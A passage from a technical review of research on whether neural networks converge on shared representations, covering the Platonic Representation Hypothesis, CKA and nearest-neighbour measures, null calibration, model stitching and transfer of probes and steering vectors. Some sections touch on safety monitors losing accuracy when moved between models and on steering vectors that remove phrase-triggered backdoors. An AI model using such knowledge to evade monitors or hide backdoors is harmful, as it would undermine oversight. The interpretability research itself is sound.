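The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers trained in several ways. They included DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's activations over the caption's tokens and scaled all vectors to the same length. They calculated mKNN with $k = 10$ for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

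"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured each language model's ability by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Better language models were more aligned with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more aligned with language models. CLIP had the highest alignment, as expected from its training on images paired with text, but it became less aligned after fine-tuning on image classification.

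The trend was clear, but the scores were low. The highest was about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbours, about 16 times the level expected by chance.

Two later studies used the same measure on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, provide the OpenLLaMA score below, and Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, provide the scores for newer models in the last three rows:

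| Models compared | mKNN, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|
| Unrelated lists of neighbours | 0.01 |
| OpenLLaMA (language) and DINOv2 (vision) | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-8B (language) and DINOv3 (vision) | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2 (both language) | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | 0.538 |

Even two models of the same modality share only about half of their neighbours, so a score of 1 is an unrealistic standard. But the scores between vision and language models are less than a third of the best score between two vision models.

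### The link with other abilities

If models are approaching an accurate picture of the world, the more aligned ones should also perform better on other tasks. Huh and colleagues compared language models' alignment with DINOv2 to their scores on two benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, scores rose roughly in line with alignment. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, scores stayed low among the less aligned models and rose sharply among the more aligned ones.

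These correlations are hard to interpret because stronger language models tend to do better on most tests. Herbst and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 language models, using detailed captions and the vision model DINOv3. Alignment correlated strongly (r = 0.73) with scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The researchers suggest that alignment with vision is related more to world knowledge than to mathematical reasoning.

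### Why the researchers chose nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues initially used CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They thought CKA was too strict, since it might not matter exactly how similar a model considers two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also tested a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as they made the neighbourhoods smaller.

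In the idealised world that Huh and colleagues describe, all distances match across models, but the experiments mostly tested whether neighbours match. Shi and colleagues identify this as a gap between the claim and the evidence. It is reasonable to care more about close neighbours than about distant pairs such as oranges and Bill Gates, but networks E and F would pass the test perfectly without having the same geometry. The original results therefore support convergence on which things are *most* alike, and later studies dispute how much of even this trend remains after correcting for chance and sample size.

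### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Huh and colleagues discuss several limits of their hypothesis. The most basic is that some information exists in only one modality. Words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". Models with access to different information can't converge completely. The researchers suggest a weaker version, in which the amount of information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become.

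They tested this by having a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and found that longer captions produced higher alignment. Herbst and colleagues found alignment scores above 0.3 on two datasets whose captions people wrote to describe the images, about twice the scores on Wikipedia data. So part of the gap between vision and language models comes from what the captions leave out. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most data in the world.

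The hypothesis also applies only to models that perform well on many tasks. A system that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and each might work best with shortcuts that ignore most of reality. The hypothesis therefore makes no prediction about a small student model trained only to sort customer complaints. Robotics is another exception for now. Huh and colleagues saw less convergence there, partly because the hardware is expensive and slow, which limits the training data.

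Some of the convergence might come from the researchers who build the models, since they often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Huh and colleagues also leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Why similar geometry is not the same as shared features

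Two networks can have the same features and still arrange inputs differently. Networks A and C have identical features on identical neurons, but their CKA over the four photographs is

$$\frac{1 + 100}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 100^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose two networks share the same 100 uncorrelated features, all equally strong in the first network. If one feature is far stronger than the others in the second network, CKA falls to about 0.1.

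Copying a neuron has a similar effect. A hundred copies of the stripes neuron would change A's kernel exactly as much as multiplying its activation by ten. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that networks with the same set of neurons can therefore have arbitrarily different similarity tables if they contain different numbers of copies.

Superposition can also make CKA low between networks that share the same features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) analyses networks that compress the same $n$ features into $m$ neurons using independent random weights. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the expected CKA is approximately $m/n$, so two networks that each encode the same 1,000 features in 50 neurons would score only about 0.05. If the features are sparse enough, they can still be recovered from the activations.

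Liu and colleagues also found that two networks with only some features in common could score higher on CKA than two networks with identical features, if the second pair compressed them more. Trained networks may compress features in more similar ways than random weights do, so these figures are not predictions for real models. Still, CKA can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order when used to compare how many features they share.

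The features that dominate a kernel may not be the most important ones for a computation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared networks using RSA with ordinary distances, which gives more weight to features that cause large variations in the activations. Two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features.

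High similarity also does not guarantee that the features match. Networks A and B have a CKA of 1, but their directions match and their neurons do not. More generally, if two kernels are identical for a set of inputs, one representation is a rotation of the other on those inputs, so any direction in one has a counterpart in the other. But the two directions might respond to different properties that always occur together in the sample, as with A and D.

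When two networks' kernels are similar but not identical, one network can lack a feature that the other has. If one network has 100 uncorrelated, equally strong features and another has only 99 of them, their CKA is $\sqrt{99/100}$, or 0.995. The missing feature would be hard to detect from this score, and it could be the one that a safety monitor depends on.

Under stricter conditions, similar geometry does imply matching neurons. Yamins and Nayebi consider two networks whose activations at each of two successive layers, measured before the nonlinear function, are related by an invertible linear map plus an offset. They prove that if the task makes real use of every neuron's nonlinearity in the earlier layer, the neurons in that layer must match one to one, apart from their scale. With a ReLU, each neuron creates a kink in the next layer's activations at the point where it switches on. A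 linear map cannot remove the kink, so the other network must have a neuron that switches on at the same point.

Yamins and Nayebi also show that a near-perfect CKA can establish the linear relationship that the theorem requires. But the result does not extend to individual neurons in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Researchers often train SAEs on these activations.

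## What still converges after the measurements are corrected

Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models arrange captions more like vision models arrange the matching images. But stronger models also tend to be wider and deeper, and width and depth can each raise the similarity score of two models that have nothing in common. Several studies from 2026 correct for this, or for the small size of the original dataset, and they disagree about what convergence remains.

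### Width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that CKA rises with layer width for a fixed number of inputs. Suppose two networks assign random activations to every input. If the layers have few neurons, some inputs end up close together by chance, usually different ones in each network. If the layers have many more neurons than there are inputs, almost all the activation vectors are nearly perpendicular. Both kernels then have large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small entries everywhere else, so they look alike and CKA is high.

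Shi and colleagues give a formula for the score that chance alone produces. If one randomly mispairs the inputs of models A and B, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1}, \qquad P = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K)^2}{\|K\|^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $K$ is a model's kernel after centering, and $P$ roughly counts the directions along which its activations vary. For random activations in a layer of $d$ neurons, $P$ is about $nd/(n+d)$, so the average CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With the 1,024 image-caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used, that comes to 0.16 for a width of 192, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. The models in the experiment span this whole range. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower.

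The inflation also affects models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two models' layers are wide enough, their measured CKA can be close to 1 even when their true CKA is well below 1. By contrast, the chance score of mKNN stays at about 0.01 regardless of width.

Depth matters because researchers seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model produces 288 scores, while comparing a 24-layer model with an 80-layer model produces 1,920. The maximum therefore tends to be higher for deep models, even if every score is due to chance. Deep models are usually wide as well, which raises each chance score.

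### Null calibration

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with the scores that the same two models get on mispaired inputs. Their procedure, null calibration, has four steps:

1. Compute the score on the correctly paired inputs, taking the maximum over layer pairs if that is the figure to be reported.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, and compute the score again in exactly the same way. Use the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat this a few hundred times.
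3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a large language model has a CKA of 0.60. If the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.45, the calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, and the large model's advantage disappears.

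Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 image-caption pairs. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely a rotation can align two sets of activations, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85.

Models still agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, and so depends on their exact distances, showed no alignment after calibration. The proposed "Aristotelian" hypothesis is therefore that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is meant to refine the platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can have different distances.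 Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern, although the trend was clear only for the larger video models.

### Calibrating the best of many layers

Shi and colleagues question whether the loss of the CKA trend is real. The highest score in the correctly paired data should come from layers that match well. In the shuffled data, it may come from different layers, because chance scores tend to be highest in the layers whose activations vary along the most directions. If the highest chance score grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

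They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. With a debiased form of CKA, which averages zero on mispaired inputs, calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06.

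The samples are small, with only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, so no trend in those two families could reach statistical significance. Huh and colleagues also clipped extreme activations before scaling the vectors to the same length, and the results depend on this step. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. The neighbour trend is therefore less secure than it appears after calibration alone.

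Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Gröger and colleagues showed that the rise in raw CKA was poor evidence for global convergence. That rise disappears once a maximum is calibrated, but this is only weak evidence that global convergence isn't happening.

### Larger datasets

Calibration does not correct for the size of the dataset. With 1,024 inputs, ten neighbours are about 1% of the data, and two models may agree on a neighbour because the dataset contains no closer match. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour in both models might be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

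They kept the 1,024 original inputs but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web:

| Models compared | $k$ | mKNN as the collection grows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA (language) and DINOv2 (vision) | 10 | falls from 0.135 to 0.008 |
| OpenLLaMA (language) and DINOv2 (vision) | 1 | falls from 0.058 to 0.001 |
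| Two sizes of OpenLLaMA | 1 | stays between 0.59 and 0.62 |
| Two sizes of DINOv2 | 1 | stays between 0.35 and 0.45 |

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Most of the remaining matches that the researchers inspected were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed. Scores within each modality stay stable, so mKNN does not necessarily drop sharply on large collections.

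Agreement between vision and language also held steady when $k$ stayed at 1% of the collection as it grew, as did the link between alignment and language model ability. In the collection of a million, stronger language models were more aligned with DINOv2 at $k = 10{,}000$ but not at $k = 10$. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but organise the details differently. They describe this with the biologist von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the perceptual world particular to each species.

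They ruled out several simpler explanations for the collapse. It persisted when they reselected the best layers for each collection size, used other vision and language models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words. Relaxing the one-to-one pairing of images and captions also lowered mKNN, but they treat this as a weakness of the measure, because extra captions for the same image take the place of other neighbours.

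This reading also casts doubt on the Aristotelian hypothesis. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local each contain about 1% of the dataset, so Koepke and colleagues regard them as coarse too. In their view, the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that vanished both reflect the same overlap in broad categories.

Even at the original scale, the trend seems to have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line predicted the recent models' alignment less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikipedia text. The vision models were all versions of DINOv2, so a newer vision model might give a different result.

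Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the collection while keeping $k$ fixed changes the test, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each input in a denser collection and the comparison therefore covers shorter distances. In their measurements on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, mKNN fell with every tenfold increase in size by about 73% for vision-language pairs, 38% for pairs of vision models and 2% for copies of Pythia-410M with different seeds.

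The reply mainly means that the collapse does not undermine the agreement that Huh and colleagues measured at the coarser scale. Both groups still accept that vision and language models agree less at short distances. Agreement declines much more slowly within a modality, which shows that the test itself does not cause the drop.

### Looking for the missing detail

Koepke and colleagues then compared models on ImageNet, whose class labels let them separate differences between classes from differences within a class. Google's Gemini model wrote descriptions of the images for the language models. As in Huh and colleagues' test, longer descriptions raised alignment, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Missing information in the captions therefore probably does not explain the whole gap.

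With long descriptions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its level between two vision models. RSA, which compares the order of all the distances, reached only 51% to 58%. The difference comes from the main directions of variation. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the top three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all directions included. Including the remaining directions hardly lowered the agreement between two vision models or two language models, so they were not just noise.

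One result fits the split between coarse and fine structure less well. Within individual classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of its level between vision models. For the average positions of whole classes, RSA between vision and language models was 0.79, which is 84% of the score for the least similar pair of vision models. If the two modalities mainly failed to share fine detail, the percentage within classes should be clearly lower than the percentage for class averages. The neighbour tests are therefore stronger evidence for a sharp split.

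### Relationships and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared mKNN with CKA. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain the contrast in results, so You, Jang and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

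They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. It can be built by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to furthest apart and linking each pair unless earlier links already connect it. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

Networks E and F from the earlier example place five animals along a line in the same order but at different distances. Both networks' trees link lion to tiger, tiger to zebra, zebra to horse and horse to jellyfish, so the trees match perfectly, though CKA is only 0.75. In network G, the tiger and the zebra swap places. F and G share only two of their four links, despite a CKA of 0.99.

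You et al. repeated the comparison of 204 vision-language pairs. After calibration, the two models' trees overlapped more than chance would explain in every pair, and larger models generally had more overlap. The tree scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. They conclude that models converge on which items are related to each other, globally as well as locally.

They then made both measures depend on distance. A shared link or neighbour now counted for

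$$w = \left(\frac{\text{shorter distance}}{\text{longer distance}}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where the two distances are the models' own, each rescaled to a common unit, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.

| $\tau$ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | mKNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
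| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter test can only lower the raw score. The trend with model size also flattened for both measures, which is better evidence. Even so, the first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the two models' distances typically differed by 10% to 20%. Whether such distances "agree" depends on how much precision is needed. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models.

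Shi and colleagues accept the distinction between relationships and distances but doubt that the tree reveals much about global structure. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. In network E, three of the four links are of this kind, and only the link from tiger to zebra joins separate groups. Among real vision-language pairs, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with $k = 1$. The other links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links matched more often in larger models. Vision and language models therefore seem to share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but there is little evidence that they are converging on it.

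More generally, Shi and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to tests of different strength. If two models agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and if they agree on the order, they must have the same neighbours and the same tree, but none of these implications holds in reverse.

Real models could be like E and F, with the same order of distances but a different scale. Shi and colleagues tested this by finding the best order-preserving stretch from one model's distances to the other's. It typically explained about 0.1% or less of the difference beyond what a linear rescaling explained. So vision and language models differ in which pairs are further apart, not only in how much further.

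### Sparse components

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbours could match better than distances. They suppose that each object has a small set of attributes, the same for every model, and that a model represents the object as the sum of its attributes' directions, plus some noise. Each model has its own directions and strengths for the attributes. Two objects that share many attributes will be close together in any good model, but their exact distance depends on the strengths. Networks A and C are a simple case, since they encode hooves and stripes at different strengths.

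To test this, they trained a separate SAE on each of 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, vision and image-text models, then computed mKNN from the SAE latents instead of the original activations. The score rose for most pairs of models, especially between modalities, and the few exceptions were mainly pairs within the same modality. Since nothing in the training encouraged the SAEs to resemble one another, this is good evidence that sparse components carry much of the alignment. However, they removed latents that were active on more than 10% or less than 0.001% of the inputs, which might explain some of the increase. The models had at most 4 billion parameters.

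Two other results fit the idea that models share attributes but each model's quirks obscure them. Subtracting a model's average activation raised its alignment with every other model. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, presumably because their training data contained more examples of the common words.

Bangachev and colleagues also suggest that wide models may really be more alike, because a wider layer has room for directions that are closer to perpendicular, so attributes interfere less with one another. In their SAEs, the latents' directions overlapped less as width increased. They doubt that calculations with random activations describe real models well, but null calibration shuffles the models' actual activations instead.

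### Two language models

The dispute over the platonic hypothesis mostly concerns vision and language models, which differ in their data, training and input. Pairs of language models trained on similar text are an easier case and score much higher. When six language models from different families read the same ImageNet descriptions, Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 within classes. Two vision models from the same family scored about 0.95 over all the images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 0.82. Scores also depend on the input, and one pair of language models from different families reached only 0.75 on the short original Wikipedia captions.

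So the collapse of neighbour agreement between images and captions says little about two language models. But a high score between language models is not necessarily due to what they learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They found that *untrained* copies of the models were more alike than the trained ones:

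| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 5$ | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Width probably inflates both CKA scores, since most of these models have far more dimensions than there are questions. Width cannot explain the neighbour overlap, which would be below 0.01 by chance. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the architecture all the models share. For example, two untrained transformers may both place questions with similar wording close together.

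Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart, which is true of these scores, but the similarity between trained models isn't necessarily left over from before training. The similarity between untrained models might reflect wording, while the somewhat lower similarity between trained models reflects meaning. A raw score of 0.6 could result from either. Matches between individual features are better evidence of learning in this respect, because Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks, and Gerasimov and colleagues found few recurring latents in them.

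Models' representations were also more alike on questions that most models got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on those that at least ten answered correctly. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, and so did two other models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. One would expect the opposite if models became alike by representing the world accurately. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions but negligible for common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. They did not test this explanation, and the hard and easy questions may differ in other ways, such as how similar the questions within each group are.

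Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that models encode a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently. However, they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop may depend heavily on where the layers are divided.

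## Swapping representations between models and comparing their algorithms

CKA and similar scores compare how two models arrange inputs, but they do not show whether one model could use the other's activations. Researchers can test this directly by swapping activations between models. Networks A and C from the animal example have a CKA of only 0.71, yet C's later layers work perfectly with A's activations once a simple map rescales them. Researchers can also work out and compare the steps by which each model reaches its answers, though this is much harder and most detailed comparisons involve very small networks.

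### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, when they found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method:

1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
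2. Keep the sender's layers up to a chosen point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Connect them with a simple trainable map, the stitch. In convolutional networks this is usually one linear map that acts in the same way at every position in the image.
4. Train only the stitch, using the training data for the task.
5. Compare the combined network's test error with the receiver's own.

If $S_{\le \ell}$ stands for the sender's layers up to $\ell$, $R_{>\ell}$ for the receiver's later layers and $L$ for the error, the stitching penalty is

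$$\min_{s}\ L\big(R_{>\ell}\circ s\circ S_{\le \ell}\big) - L(R).$$

A penalty near zero means that the receiver works about as well with the sender's activations as with its own.

The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points for image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and at most about 5 points between networks trained on labels and networks trained without them. CKA scores for the same kinds of pairs were inconsistent and sometimes close to zero. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is the better test because it ignores irrelevant activity. For example, appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector would lower CKA, but a stitch can discard them. As a control, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially in later layers.

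*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two kinds of measure by showing that the alignment of two models' kernels can bound the error after stitching. The reverse does not hold, as A and C show.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small ResNets they could stitch a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. The receiver's early layers would not normally get such heavily processed input. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitch was producing activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but happened to give the right answers.

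### How a stitch can succeed with different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise digits and ignore colour, and another to recognise colours from images that contained no digits. They then trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network on images in which each digit always appeared on its own background colour. The stitch worked at every layer, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

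The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on plain patches of colour, using a receiver trained only on grey digits. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task. They also replaced the sender with random noise, generated as a separate cluster of vectors for each class, and the stitch still worked.

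Larger networks gave more varied results. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet that removes useful texture, so networks have to rely more on shape:

| Sender and receiver | Stitch before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the final classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15% | 25% | 88% | 78% |
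| ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet | 58% | 62% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 49% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches succeed largely because the sender's activations form a tight cluster for each class. Suppose that the ten cluster centres are $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{10}$ and that none is a weighted sum of the others. For any ten targets $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$, there is then a matrix $M$ with

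$$M\mu_c = t_c \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

The targets can be any activations that the receiver assigns to the right classes. It makes no difference whether the sender formed its clusters from digits, colours or birdsong. The researchers could stitch a digit classifier to itself so that it called every 7 an 8.

This explanation fits late layers best, because a good classifier has mostly separated the classes by then. Early layers of networks for complicated images have not yet done so, and noise failed as a sender in the first two positions of the ImageNet network. Successful stitches between early layers are therefore better evidence of shared information, although the digit experiments show that they are not conclusive on an easy task. Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues trained each of the larger stitches for only 20 epochs, so training may have missed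 a suitable map.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* replies to these results. It attributes the false matches to ordinary stitching, which does not account for the input changes each network ignores. It also argues that training a stitch only to give the right output is too lenient, while requiring it to reproduce the receiver's activations exactly is too strict, since some of those activations may not affect later layers. It instead trains the combined network to imitate the receiver's activations from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer. This requirement would be harder to meet with a stitch that merely sends each class to some convenient point.

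### Translation without a trained stitch

A method that never trains on the task has less opportunity to invent a match. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2023), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, replace each activation vector with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of inputs, called anchors:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(h(x), h(a_k))\big).$$

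If the horse and the tiger are the anchors, the zebra's relative representation is (0.71, 0.71) in both A and B, because rotation does not change angles. In C, where the stripes neuron is ten times as active, it is (0.10, 1.00). Relative representations therefore require more similar geometry than stitching does.

Relative representations require no learned map between the two networks, but the later layers must be trained on them from the start, and both networks need matching anchors. When the networks process different languages, the anchors can be translations of the same texts. Moschella and colleagues trained a text classifier with an encoder for one language, then replaced the encoder with one for another language. The classifier kept much of its accuracy with relative representations based on such anchors, but performed close to chance with ordinary activations.

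*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between two text-embedding models. It trains on a separate collection of embeddings from each model, with no matching texts to pair them. The training has three objectives: translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from the target model's real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the similarities between texts. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct vectors, and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without an error.

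This is strong evidence of similar geometry, because the method uses only the shape of each collection. The method also works only if that shape is irregular enough. In network A, swapping the two neurons exchanges the horse and the tiger but leaves the set of four points unchanged, so no unpaired method could determine which animal was which. Large collections of real text presumably have few such symmetries. The result also concerns finished embeddings, which developers usually train to place texts with similar meanings close together. The activations in the middle of a language model are not trained for this.

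### Moving probes and steering vectors between language models

Steering vectors make a useful test because researchers usually find the vector in one model and learn the map to another model from unrelated text. If the mapped vector has the same effect in the second model, that effect can't be the result of training the map to produce it.

Researchers can find the map without running the models on text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses the models' unembedding vectors, from which a model calculates each token's score. Two models with the same vocabulary each have an unembedding vector for every token, and these pairs are enough to find a linear map between the two spaces. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour, were mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion version. They usually had similar effects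 to the 8-billion model's own steering vectors. These models belong to one family, so they are a fairly easy case.

Other methods learn the map from the two models' activations on the same text. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) moved vectors this way between models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some vectors made models refuse harmful requests, and others removed backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase.

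Transfer can also fail almost completely. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested vectors that control the output language in two sizes of Gemma 2. For Bulgarian and Czech, the small model's own vectors succeeded 31% and 42% of the time, while vectors transferred from the larger model succeeded 1% and 2% of the time. Transfer generally worked better for languages more common in a sample of web text, so these two are probably not typical. Still, rare concepts seem riskier to transfer than common ones, even within one model family.

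Kim and colleagues used a common activation space for several models both as the basis for a shared SAE and to transfer probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. They trained one probe for each of nine properties on four models together, then applied the probes unchanged to OLMo, which they had added to the space after the other four. The average AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. Probes trained separately for each of the original models averaged 0.963. Matching OLMo's activations to those of the other models took only about 10,000 positions in unlabelled text.

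A probe could score well on some of these tests without detecting the intended property. In the toxicity test, the toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing comments from news. The more informative tests took both kinds of example from the same dataset. On OLMo, the AUROC was 0.970 for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests and 0.863 for distinguishing anger from joy. For a test of social bias, it was 0.853, compared with at least 0.956 on the four original models. A monitor can therefore transfer well on average but lose much of its accuracy on one property.

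Kim and colleagues also translated an activation from the middle of one model (the sender) and passed it to the upper layers of another (the receiver), using a map that wasn't trained for this purpose. The combined model chose the same next token as the receiver 72% to 88% of the time, which was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two original models agreed with each other. When Llama was the sender and Qwen the receiver, the combined model identified itself as Qwen. The sender's activations apparently carried the meaning of the text, while the receiver's layers largely determined how the model responded to it. The researchers swapped only the activation at the final position, which is a weaker test than swapping the activations for the whole text.

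These results apply to models that Kim and colleagues had already selected for compatibility. They also cite a negative result by Zhang and Xin (2026) for Pythia models on multi-step reasoning questions, and conclude that similar geometry does not guarantee that the receiving model can use a translated activation.

### Two ways to add numbers on a clock

Even if two models can exchange activations, they may process them differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59.

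Nanda and coauthors had already found one solution, the clock algorithm. The network first places every number on a circle, as

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

where the whole number $k$ is the frequency and determines how far apart consecutive numbers are. It then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$

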